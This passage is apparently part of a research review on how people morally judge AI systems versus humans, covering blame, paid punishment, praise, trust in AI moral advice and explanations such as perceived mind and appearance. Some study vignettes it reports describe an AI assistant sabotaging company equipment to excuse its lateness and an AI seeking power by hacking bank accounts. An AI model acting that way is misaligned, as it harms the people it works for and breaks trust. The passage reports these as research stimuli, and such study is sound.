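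Participants did not shift all of the responsibility to the general who sent the AI. They held the general less responsible than they held a human pilot who dropped the bomb. They also held the AI itself responsible, rating it above the midpoint of the scale on average, although philosophers on all sides of the debate about responsibility gaps agree that this makes little sense.

### Paying to punish

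Most of these ratings cost the rater nothing. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people had to pay to express their disapproval. Some participants first chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a project that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, most of them read advice to be selfish or generous, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4.

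Another 633 Americans then acted as judges. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The judges knew what the person had chosen, whether the advice had favored selfishness or generosity, and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they did not see the text. Here are the average amounts they spent on punishing selfish choices:

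| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

With no advice, the figure was 5.41. Participants therefore punished decision-makers who had received selfish advice somewhat less, and those who had ignored generous advice more, but it made almost no difference who had given the advice. The confidence intervals rule out an effect of the source larger than about half a point on the 20-point scale, which is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone.

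The researchers had expected a difference because they thought a human adviser could take on more of the responsibility for bad advice than an AI could, leaving less for the person who followed it. Judges did consider selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but didn't punish them more.

This result is limited evidence about machines. Only humans lost money, since nobody can fine a language model. Each judge also saw both kinds of adviser, which may have evened out the ratings. The result also concerns advice, which is different from delegation. Kneer and Christen cite experiments by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

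### Discrimination and driving

Discrimination is one domain where people go easier on machines. Leib and colleagues cite work by Bigman and colleagues (2023), who found that people felt more moral outrage when a human discriminated than when an algorithm did. But outrage differs from judgments of wrongness or responsibility. As in the case of the pilots, people might consider two acts equally wrong and still be less angry at the machine. An algorithm that discriminates also has developers and an employer behind it, and people who give the algorithm a low rating may or may not blame them instead.

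The evidence on driving is mixed. Leib and colleagues also cite Awad and colleagues (2020), who studied crashes of cars that a person and an automated system control together, and found that people blamed the human more when both made mistakes. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), who are among the researchers who have found that people blame automated vehicles more than humans.

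These findings may be compatible. People could blame a driver more than the system in a shared-control car, and also blame a fully automated car more than a human who made the same mistake driving without automation. In a shared-control car, the driver and the system are involved in the same crash, and the driver may have had a duty to watch the system and take over, whereas a fully automated car has no driver with that duty.

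### Matched comparisons and divided blame

The cars illustrate a difference between two kinds of study that reviews often list together. In matched comparisons, such as the lifeguard and life-support experiments, one group judges a human and another judges a machine doing the same thing in the same position. In studies of divided blame, each participant rates both a human and a machine in the same story, usually in different roles. Only matched comparisons can reveal a human–machine asymmetry, because in studies of divided blame the two agents have done different things.

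Carro and Lagnado used a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to a theft from bank accounts. About 160 people in the United States and Britain each read one of three versions, which differed in how much freedom the AI had, and rated each agent's blame separately from 0 to 100.

| What happens | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
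| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power and chooses hacking to fund it | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the AI more than the user in the second row, where the user only asked for money and the AI committed the crime. Most people would also blame a human assistant more than a boss who had given such an innocent instruction, so this row alone doesn't show that people generally blame AI more than humans. The result reverses in the first row because there the user proposed the crime.

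The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out. This is much closer to a matched comparison, because it shows how people judge a human and an AI in the same position. Participants now consistently saw the human as the greater cause of the theft. The version with a direct order to hack is the most informative, because participants saw the human as the greater cause both when giving the order and when carrying it out. Position in the chain therefore can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people see an AI that follows orders as a tool with little autonomy, whereas a human can refuse.

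Participants in these studies also did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame among the agents. The two ratings in the first row add up to 134 and those in the second to 124. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and reduced the user's part, but not the AI's. In the experiment with the pilot and the general, by contrast, participants assigned more responsibility to the general and less to the AI pilot. A low rating for one agent therefore does not show whether participants blamed another agent more, or which one.

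### Outcomes and intentions

Drawing on some 80 experiments, César Hidalgo and colleagues conclude in their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people judge machines by their outcomes and humans by their intentions. This general rule would explain why a machine might be judged more harshly than a person after an honest mistake and less harshly after a deliberate wrong. It also fits the finding on discrimination, if people assume that a human who discriminates is prejudiced and that an algorithm is not.

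If the rule were general, a change in outcome should affect judgments of machines more than judgments of humans. Bigman and Gray tested something close to this with the missile strike. In one version, the missile missed the terrorist and killed four children. In the other, it killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. The better outcome raised permissibility scores overall, with no reliable sign of a larger effect for the computer than for the officer. Across the two outcomes, the computer scored about 1.6 points lower than the officer on the 5-point scale. The question was about who should decide, so this is only indirect evidence about blame.

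The rescue experiments offer another test because they separate an outcome, the number of people saved, from fault, which depends on what people did beforehand. In the pooled results of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, the number saved mattered about as much for human lifeguards as for robot ones. People were at least as concerned with justice when they judged the robot. Fault mattered more for robots than for humans, although this difference was not reliable under a more cautious statistical model.

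The bombing of the surrendering soldiers is harder to fit to the rule. The outcome was terrible, so people who judge machines by outcomes should have rated the AI pilot severely, yet they held it much less responsible than the human. The human pilot's cruel intention probably doesn't explain the difference, because people did not consider the human's act more wrong than the AI's.

Laakasuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer (2021) in which a human or a robot unknowingly pollutes groundwater. When the pollution did no harm, people thought the robot's action was more wrong than the human's. If people judged machines by outcomes, they should have judged the robot favorably here. Carro and Lagnado cite the same paper for the finding that people blamed the robot less than a human or a corporation, so which one people judge more harshly again seems to depend on the measure.

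The claim may still hold for ordinary accidents, where good intentions are a natural excuse for a human and people may not think to excuse a machine in the same way. The lifeguard, life-support and pilot experiments did not vary intentions, so they can't directly test the half about intentions. But the claim fails too often to be a reliable general guide to which agent people will judge more harshly.

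### The directions compared

The results vary at least as much with the measure as with the domain. The largest penalties for machines appear when researchers ask who should decide, and the largest penalties for humans appear when they ask how responsible the agent is. The differences between humans and machines are smaller or absent when people judge the act itself or pay to punish someone. The table excludes studies of divided blame. Effect sizes are in standard deviations (SD), and those for life support and punishment are approximate conversions from the reported scores.

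| Domain and act | Source | Measure | Harsher on | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: saving the party at fault | *Innocence over utilitarianism* | Approval | Machine | 0.29 SD |
| Rescue: saving the innocent party | *Innocence over utilitarianism* | Approval | Neither | 0.06 SD, not reliable |
| Medicine: turning off life support, patient in a coma | Laakasuo and colleagues | Approval | Machine | 0.4 to 0.6 SD |
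| Medicine: keeping life support on | Laakasuo and colleagues | Approval | Neither, in most experiments | No reliable gap |
| Medicine: withdrawing a respirator at the patient's request | Laakasuo and colleagues | Approval | Unclear | 0.2 SD, not reliable |
| Driving, parole, surgery, missile strikes | Bigman and Gray | Whether the agent should decide | Machine | 0.62 to 1.61 SD |
| War: bombing surrendering soldiers | Kneer and Christen | Wrongness | Neither | No reliable gap |
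| War: bombing surrendering soldiers | Kneer and Christen | Pilot's moral responsibility | Human | 0.62 to 1.22 SD |
| Discrimination | Bigman and colleagues | Moral outrage | Human | Direction only |
| Money: a person's selfish choice after human or AI advice | Leib and colleagues | Paid punishment | Neither | 0.03 SD or less |

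## Praise, trust and moral advice

In most experiments on the human–machine asymmetry, someone dies or suffers a wrong, and participants judge the responsible agent. Few researchers have asked whether a machine gets less credit than a person for behaving well.

### Credit for good conduct

*Artificial virtue* (Gamez, Shank and colleagues, 2020) described a human or an AI behaving virtuously or viciously, and asked participants how virtuous or vicious the agent was. The scenarios dealt with truth, justice, fear, wealth and honor, which are traditional subjects of virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. Participants attributed virtue and vice less strongly to the AI than to the human. *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in two experiments with 613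 and 584 participants.

A machine therefore gets less credit for telling the truth, but is also marked down less for lying. Suppose that raters give a person 80 points out of 100 for an honest act and 20 for a lie, and give a machine 70 and 30. Both average 50, so a test with equal numbers of honest acts and lies would show no gap. But a machine that always told the truth would score 10 points below a person who did the same.

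The wording of the story also affects praise. In the early experiments of *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants held both robots and humans more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. The researchers then removed descriptions of the agents' mental states and clarified the question about responsibility. The pattern reversed, and participants gave both robots and humans more praise and credited them with more intention when the outcome was good. Since both changes were made, it is hard to tell which one caused the reversal.

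This evidence is thin compared with the research on blame, and the same four researchers ran all three virtue experiments. Results about blame can't substitute for evidence about praise if praise works differently. *New Empirical Study on Standing to Praise* (2026) points to growing support for the view that praise has social functions of its own, such as building relationships and showing that people share values.

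### Effort, sacrifice and motive

Shank and colleagues explain the weaker judgments by the kind of mind people see in a machine. They distinguish experience, which includes emotions and sensations, from agency, which includes intentions and the capacity to act. Participants' beliefs about both helped account for the difference between judgments of AIs and humans, and beliefs about experience accounted for more of it. But the researchers measured these beliefs rather than changing them, so the beliefs may not be the cause.

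The explanation is plausible because people often praise an act when the agent gave something up or showed concern for others. Someone who returns a lost wallet full of cash could have used the money. If a robot returns the wallet, an onlooker may think that it had no use for money, no temptation to resist and no sympathy for the owner. The owner benefits just as much, but the onlooker learns less about the robot's character than they would about a person's.

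Research on humans gives this idea some indirect support. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) describes an earlier finding that people distrusted someone less for making a utilitarian choice if that person had found the decision very difficult. The virtue experiments varied only who acted and whether the behavior was good or bad, so they can't show whether effort, sacrifice or motive explains the difference.

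### Enforcing other people's rules

A machine that has no use for money may earn little praise for honesty, but people may also think that nobody can bribe it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an AI for enforcing moral rules that others have made.

In the first experiment, a shoe company put either an AI or an executive in charge of checking that it made its shoes ethically. On a 7-point scale, participants' willingness to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. A second experiment, with 396 Australian students, produced similar gaps for milk and T-shirts. A third experiment, about a bank, had the largest gap, with average ratings of 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human. Its participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

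The fourth experiment tested whether this suspicion explained the preference. The researchers told some of the 601 participants that the agent had previously put profit before ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear in this group, but it stayed at about 0.3 points whether or not the agent had a bad record. Participants suspected the human more than the AI even when both had the same record, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

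In the stories used in these four experiments, the company's executives also earned more when profits rose. This gave a human executive a reason to cheat that the AI did not have. People who prefer an AI to an executive with a bonus at stake might not prefer it to an independent inspector.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers no longer described the human as an executive. They asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying agreed labor standards, which is too close to 50 to show a preference, and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. The experiment shows that people accept an AI more readily for enforcing rules than for making them, but not that they prefer an AI to a human for either task.

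### One bad assistant

A single act can also change what people think of other machines. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, wrote a story about an office assistant, either human or AI. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone's work. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various good and bad things.

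In the first experiment, with 720 Americans, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The sabotage lowered opinions of chatbot assistants in general and of human personal assistants in general, with no reliable difference between the two. In the second experiment, with 684 Americans, the assistant had a name, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

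| Who was rated | Bad conduct: ordinary act | Bad conduct: sabotage | Good conduct: ordinary act | Good conduct: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | 2.38 | 5.17 | 4.71 | 3.16 |
| The human assistant | 2.70 | 5.58 | 4.97 | 2.70 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.44 | 4.50 |

After the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general 1.1 points more likely to behave badly, but their opinion of humans in general barely changed. They also thought AIs less likely to behave well, though the size of this drop is uncertain because the paper's overall average for AIs' good conduct, 4.71, is lower than both of the averages it should combine.

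The pattern was different for the two assistants themselves. The sabotage raised expectations of bad conduct by almost the same amount for both, but it lowered expectations of good conduct more for the human (2.3 points) than for the AI (1.6 points).

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. People also know far more about humans, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one dishonest human assistant. Neither explanation requires people to hold machines to a harsher moral standard. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly than humans.

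In evaluations, raters who have just seen one model misbehave may mark down the next one. Manoli and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate a second AI, so this is a conjecture.

### Utilitarian advisers

Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom on whom they would trust for moral advice. In the first, 1,008 participants read advice from two humans or two AIs. In one dilemma, a person hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby so the soldiers won't find the whole group. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Each adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

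Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means of saving the others, as with the baby, but more when it was a side effect, as with the gas. This pattern partly reflected what participants would have chosen. After accounting for how much participants agreed with the advice, the researchers found that they trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

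Good advice also seems to raise people's expectations of an AI less than their expectations of a human. The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser again on a different problem. Agreeing with an AI did not have this effect.

The British experiments found no extra penalty for machines that gave utilitarian advice, although the headline of the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* could suggest one by adding "especially when it's utilitarian". In the second experiment, with 1,030 participants, the penalty for recommending a killing was larger for human advisers after the researchers accounted for agreement. But *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), based on 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that the preference for human advisers was stronger when the advice was utilitarian. The extra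 penalty may therefore depend on the country or the dilemma.

Although participants distrusted utilitarian advisers, they expected AIs to be utilitarian. In the second experiment, they were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the last experiment, 377 participants compared advice from four advisers on whether a man should kill a colleague to stop a bomb from killing everyone else. One adviser always recommended the killing, one always rejected it, and two changed their advice when details of the story changed. Participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected it. They then learned that at least one adviser was an AI and guessed which. About 49 percent chose the one who always recommended the killing, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

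### Expecting is not approving

People who expect machines to be utilitarian don't necessarily want them to be. In Myers and Everett's results, the adviser whom participants most often took for an AI was not the one they trusted most. Readers may miss this distinction when researchers report what people "expect", because the word can express a prediction, as in "I expect it to rain", or a demand, as in "I expect you to be on time".

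A rating item such as "Did the AI act as you would expect?" has the same problem. One rater might answer yes because the AI did what it should have done. Another, who thinks machines are cold calculators, might also answer yes while disliking the AI's choice because it seemed cold. An evaluator who wants a prediction should ask what the AI will probably do, and one who wants a norm judgment should ask what it ought to do.

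Still, participants in Myers and Everett's second experiment trusted advisers more when the advice surprised them less. But unsurprising advice increased trust less for AI advisers than for human ones, so doing what people predict may not be enough for an AI to earn their trust.

### Before and after reading the advice

People's stated preference for human advice also depends on whether they have seen the alternatives. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas in a similar style, and divided 642 participants into three groups.

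| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | The adviser they would prefer | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes people who were resistant at first and became more accepting as they saw the quality of the AI's reasoning. But each group contained different people, so the experiment did not track whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers acknowledge that the question also changed between the first two groups. The drop from 73 to 53 percent may come partly from that change, because someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human.

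The last two groups make a better comparison because they read the same answers and chose on the same basis. Naming the sources raised the share choosing the human's answer by about 7 percentage points. This is a label effect, a change in judgment caused by what people are told about the source while the text stays the same.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, however, participants who had read both answers chose the AI less often than those who had read neither. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. In these cases, Appiah's advice gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's was more abstract.

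Choosing an answer as more useful is also different from judging it morally right. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed GPT-4's success to its persuasiveness and to its having reached a "cultural average" through training. Many readers could find an answer useful for those reasons even if it isn't morally better.

Trust also does not determine how much advice influences people. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 participants accepted advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, from Springer Nature Communities, describes an experiment in which participants accepted a manager's moral verdict on an employee about equally whether the manager was human or AI. In the 12-country study, participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human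 ones but still tended to move their moral judgments toward the AI's advice.

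## Why the same act is judged differently

People judge machines more harshly than humans in some situations and more leniently in others, so a good explanation has to account for both. Psychologists have looked for the cause in the kind of mind people see in a machine, what they think it knew and wanted, how it looks, how competent it seems, and how easily they can empathize with a human in its place. In the most informative experiments, researchers change one of these factors and check whether the difference between judgments of humans and machines changes too. Other studies only measure the factor, which can show that it correlates with the difference but not that it causes it.

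### Perceived mind

People tend to see humans as high in both agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling), and machines as moderate in agency and low in experience. If this difference causes the asymmetry in moral judgments, people should judge a machine more like a human when it seems to have more agency or experience.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* reports a test of this idea with 625 people in the United Kingdom. They read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, each combining high or low agency with high or low experience. In nine stories, Alice did things such as accidentally digging through a grave or giving women smaller raises. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

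The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much weight people gave to harm (H) and intention (I) when they judged wrongness (W), with each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine with low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I
- Machine with high agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

The HI term adds extra wrongness when an act is both harmful and intentional. For the most severe harm (H = 1), the equations give these wrongness scores:

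| Severe harm | Human | Machine, low agency | Machine, high agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental (I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Fully intended (I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

People judged a low-agency machine more harshly than a human for a severe accident and more leniently for deliberate harm. When the machine had higher agency, people judged it more like a human in both cases. Changes in experience had no consistent effect.

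The result for harm is stronger than the result for intention. The equations leave out terms that were not statistically reliable in both of the researchers' models. With those terms restored, the equations still show people giving harm less weight when a machine had high agency, but they no longer show people giving intention more weight at typical levels of harm. The evidence on experience is also inconclusive, because its estimated effect on the weight of harm was positive in one model and negative in the other.

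Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found a larger role for experience. In the first study, 180 people read about AI systems that did wrong, such as one that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived experience on a 7-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, and each extra point of agency with about 1. But Joo counted awareness as part of agency, while the British experiment counted it as part of experience, so the two studies compared slightly different things.

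That first study could show only a correlation. In later experiments, Joo tried to change how much mind people saw in an AI, for example by giving it a name, a dog and a favorite film. Joo reports that seeing more mind increased blame. Emotions may also affect other moral judgments. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found that people credited robots with more moral knowledge when the robots had emotional backstories.

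How much mind people perceive in machines may also help explain why they don't want machines to make moral decisions. In Bigman and Gray's studies, the belief that machines lack a complete mind statistically accounted for part of this aversion.

But perceived mind can't fully explain the asymmetry. If people blame an agent less when they see less mind in it, they should generally blame machines less than humans. That fits the AI pilot that bombed surrendering soldiers, but not the robot in the mine, which people blamed more than the repairman for leaving the train alone.

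### Knowledge, intention and the path to blame

A more specific explanation is that people attribute different knowledge and intentions to machines. According to the path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe proposed in 2014, people first consider whether the agent caused the harm, then whether it did so intentionally. If it did, they consider its reasons; if not, they consider whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to.

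People could treat a machine differently at any of these steps. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't understand pollution might see its pollution as an accident it couldn't prevent, while someone who thinks the robot understood the danger would want to know why it went ahead.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how readily people attribute such mental states to robots. In their groundwater story mentioned earlier, a new fertilizer causes the pollution. The 513 American participants read about an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The agent either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the pollution either made many people ill or did no harm because heavy rain diluted it.

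The agent's knowledge accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22 percent of the variation in blame. Whether the agent was an employee, a company or a robot accounted for almost none of the variation in wrongness and about 4 percent of the variation in blame. Participants generally attributed similar degrees of knowledge and desire to all three. They could also choose weaker descriptions, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, but they didn't prefer these for the robot.

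Participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people became ill. They also blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, although this drop was only barely reliable when the robot knew about the pollution and not reliable when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after serious harm, people want to find a human who can answer for it. Participants attributed broadly similar knowledge and desires to all three agents, so differences in these are unlikely to be the main reason they blamed the robot less.

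Kneer and Stuart used a similar story in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* but varied the robot's abilities. The simplest robot understood potatoes, dollars and crop yields, but had no concept of pollution or human health. A more capable robot had those concepts, could use language, and could form and test ideas about what people were thinking. The most capable also had something like emotions, such as "distress" when its battery was low.

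All three robots used the fertilizer although they knew of a 20 percent chance of pollution. The 347 participants thought the simplest robot knew less about the risk and blamed it less than the other two, but they considered its action just as wrong. Giving a robot something like emotions made no reliable difference, which fits the British finding that agency matters more than experience.

This experiment shows that what people think a robot understands can affect how much they blame it. But the second robot differed from the simplest one in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the concept of pollution, language or an understanding of other minds made the difference. The experiment also didn't put a human in the robot's role, so it can't show how much of the asymmetry these abilities explain.

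### Appearance

Most stories call the agent a robot or an AI and leave readers to imagine what it looks like. Malle and Scheutz tested whether appearance matters by adding drawings to the mine dilemma. Participants saw a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI, and the text for the two robots was identical.

The table shows how much more blame people gave each agent for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die. A negative number means more blame for letting the four die.

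| Experiment | Participants | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, switch | 633 | +20 | −7 |
| Second, switch | 941 | +18 | +13 |
| Third, chute | 423 | +18 | −5 |

The figures for the first experiment come from the version with neutral wording. In another version, the robot had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", and the asymmetry disappeared.

In the first and third experiments, people judged the humanoid robot much like the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of a rational agent that feels little guilt, so its choice to sacrifice one person seems less blameworthy. People may instead judge a human-looking robot by the standard they use for humans.

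The evidence for this explanation is weak. The second and largest experiment did not replicate the result. In the first, participants judged only the mechanical robot reliably differently from the human, but the difference between the two robots was not reliable. In the third, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

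Looking more human can also count against a robot. Robots that look almost human often unsettle people, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether this effect extends to moral judgments. They gave 150 visitors to a Finnish library and 398 people online a set of sacrificial dilemmas, shown beside a human, Honda's Asimo robot, or one of two eerily human-looking robots. People rated the same choices as less moral when one of the eerie robots made them.

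*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) reports a later experiment with 624 people that used photographs of whole bodies instead of faces. When a robot looked unsettling, participants rated its utilitarian choices as less moral and its rule-based choices as more moral. Controlling for perceived mind barely changed this pattern, which suggests that appearance can affect judgments in ways that don't depend on perceived mind. A second experiment, with 221 people and computer-made faces, found no effect of appearance, but earlier research had shown that those faces did not reliably unsettle people.

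These results conflict, so they don't establish whether people will judge a human-looking robot more harshly or more mildly. Malle and Scheutz used drawings, asked about blame, and chose dilemmas in which the agent operates a switch or a chute. In the uncanny valley experiments, participants saw mostly photographs or realistic images and rated how moral the decision was, and the dilemmas included more personal ones such as the footbridge. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

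### Competence and explanations

People may disapprove of a machine's decision because they doubt that it is good at the task. This could explain why they approved less of a robot doctor than a human one when it turned off life support, but often not when it left life support on. If the prognosis is wrong, turning off the ventilator kills someone who might have recovered, so leaving it on may seem safer to people who don't trust the doctor.

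In Laakasuo and colleagues' fifth study of life-support decisions, 1,089 participants read about a human or robot doctor who either was precise and admired by colleagues or constantly made mistakes. When the doctors were competent, participants approved of the human turning off life support only 0.15 points more than the robot doing so, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.37, so the true gap could be zero.

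However, a 0.47-point gap then appeared for leaving life support on. Across both decisions, the doctors' competence did not reliably change the gap between the human and the robot. Doubts about competence may therefore explain part of the reaction to turning off life support, but not people's broader preference for a human doctor.

The sixth study tested whether people object to machines because they can't understand how the machines reach decisions. All 1,097 participants read about an AI that turned off life support. The AI used either a method that was easy to explain, such as a decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions, or one that was hard to explain, such as a neural network. Its stated accuracy was between 77 and 97 percent.

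People found the simpler methods much easier to explain, but this raised their approval of the decision by only 0.21 points. Explainability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by about 12 percentage points would make up for the AI being hard to explain.

The researchers conclude that perceived incompetence and limited explainability partly explain the asymmetry, but neither study measured how much of the gap these factors explain. The sixth study had no human doctor for comparison, so the figure of less than 1 percent describes differences in approval of the AI, not the gap between an AI and a human.

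High expectations could also make people harsher on machines. People who think a robot is more capable than a human may see a good decision as nothing special and a bad one as inexcusable. Laakasuo and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that it doesn't predict which decision people will consider bad.

### Empathy and excuses

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people excuse a human who refuses the sacrifice because they can imagine the human's reasons. Those reasons may include emotions. The repairman might freeze, be horrified at the thought of killing a fellow worker, or fear living with the memory. People may not imagine a robot struggling like this, so they would have less reason to excuse it.

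Stuart and Kneer describe a similar explanation for how people assign blame in car accidents. Hong (2020) found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, especially when the harm was greater, and suggested that people are more forgiving of human drivers because they identify with them.

Empathy and excuses are related but different. Someone can see why a repairman refused without feeling any sympathy for him. Malle found that blame varies with the justifications people grant to humans and machines. This supports the idea that excuses affect blame, but it is not direct evidence that empathy does.

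The harsher judgments of the pilot who canceled the drone strike are a problem for the empathy explanation, because a pilot's reluctance to launch a missile near a child should be easy to imagine. Empathy could still play a role if people think a pilot's place in the chain of command outweighs that reluctance as an excuse.

A direct test would tell participants the agent's motives. In one version, they could read that the repairman felt no reluctance and didn't care about the four miners. In another, they could read that the robot held back because it had good reason to doubt that the side rail was safe. If people are usually more lenient toward the repairman because they imagine excuses for him, they should blame him more than usual in the first version and blame the robot less than usual in the second.

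### What better information could change

Doubts about a machine's accuracy or what it knew are factual beliefs, so evaluators can address them by giving raters accurate information. These doubts may also be justified. A rater who gives a machine a lower score because it often makes mistakes is not applying an unfair standard.

Someone who thinks a machine can't deserve blame may not change their mind after learning everything a robot did, knew and was able to do. Malle and Scheutz's first group of participants rejected artificial agents more often as targets of blame (36 percent) than as targets of wrongness judgments (17 percent), so responses depended on which question was asked, as in the earlier chute experiment. An evaluator who wants to compare conduct may therefore learn more by asking whether an act was wrong than by asking about blame.

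Evaluators can control a robot's appearance because they choose the images, names and descriptions that raters see. If ratings change when only the robot's picture changes, its conduct can't be the reason.

Perceived mind and empathy are harder to classify. Evaluators can test whether a machine can plan, but people disagree about whether machines can feel. Raters may also excuse a human out of sympathy even when they have all the relevant facts.

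### From repair robots to chatbots

The robot in the mine differs from a chatbot in ways that could affect almost every step toward blame. The robot operates the switch and directly causes a death, whereas a chatbot usually gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Raters may therefore blame the user for the result, or judge the chatbot's answer without thinking about blame.

A chatbot can also explain its choices, which might make them easier to excuse because raters would no longer have to imagine its reasons. But fluent language may make the chatbot seem to understand more, which could increase blame. Kneer and Stuart found that people blamed a robot more when it could use language and understand other minds.

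A chatbot has no body, so the results for mechanical and humanoid robots don't show how people will judge it. The stationary AI in Malle and Scheutz's experiments is a closer match, and people blamed it much as they blamed the human. But when the third experiment included pictures, 45 percent of participants rejected the AI as a target of blame, compared with 26 percent for the robots. In the drone study, by contrast, people rejected the AI less often than the autonomous drone.

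Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people in 2016 had no clear idea what an "AI" was and relied on general standards of right and wrong. Many raters can now draw on their own conversations with chatbots, so even the results for the stationary AI may be out of date.

A chatbot can still seem more or less human depending on its name, personality and writing style. In Joo's experiments, which involved software rather than robots, giving an AI a name and a few human details made people see more of a mind in it, even though they never saw its face or body.

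## Which standard a machine should be held to

Judging people and machines differently biases an evaluation only if the evaluator wants to apply the same standard to both. Suppose a friend gives a poor speech and asks how it went. Many people would forgive a person who answers "You were great", but some would object to the same answer from a chatbot. If the evaluator wants to know whether the chatbot's answer is as good as the person's, raters who mark down only the chatbot distort the comparison. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the chatbot behaved as a chatbot should, and chatbots should be more honest than friends, the lower mark is correct.

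Before correcting for the asymmetry, an evaluator has to decide which differences between people and machines should count. LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether a system is aligned requires knowing for whom, to what degree and according to what standard. The same is true of asking whether a model behaves as ethically as a person. Surveys can show which standard people apply, but not whether they are right to apply it.

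### Value forks

In *Value Forks*, Kneer (2025) uses the term "value fork" for cases in which people want an artificial agent to realize different moral values from a human in an otherwise identical situation. For example, someone might want a human to obey a rule against killing but an AI to save the most lives. Not every human–machine asymmetry is a value fork. There is an asymmetry but no fork if people blame a robot more than a repairman for not diverting a train, but think both should have diverted it.

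Kneer separates whether ordinary people want different values for machines from whether they should. Most people could want different values because they misunderstand how machines work, or there could be good reasons for different values that most people have never considered.

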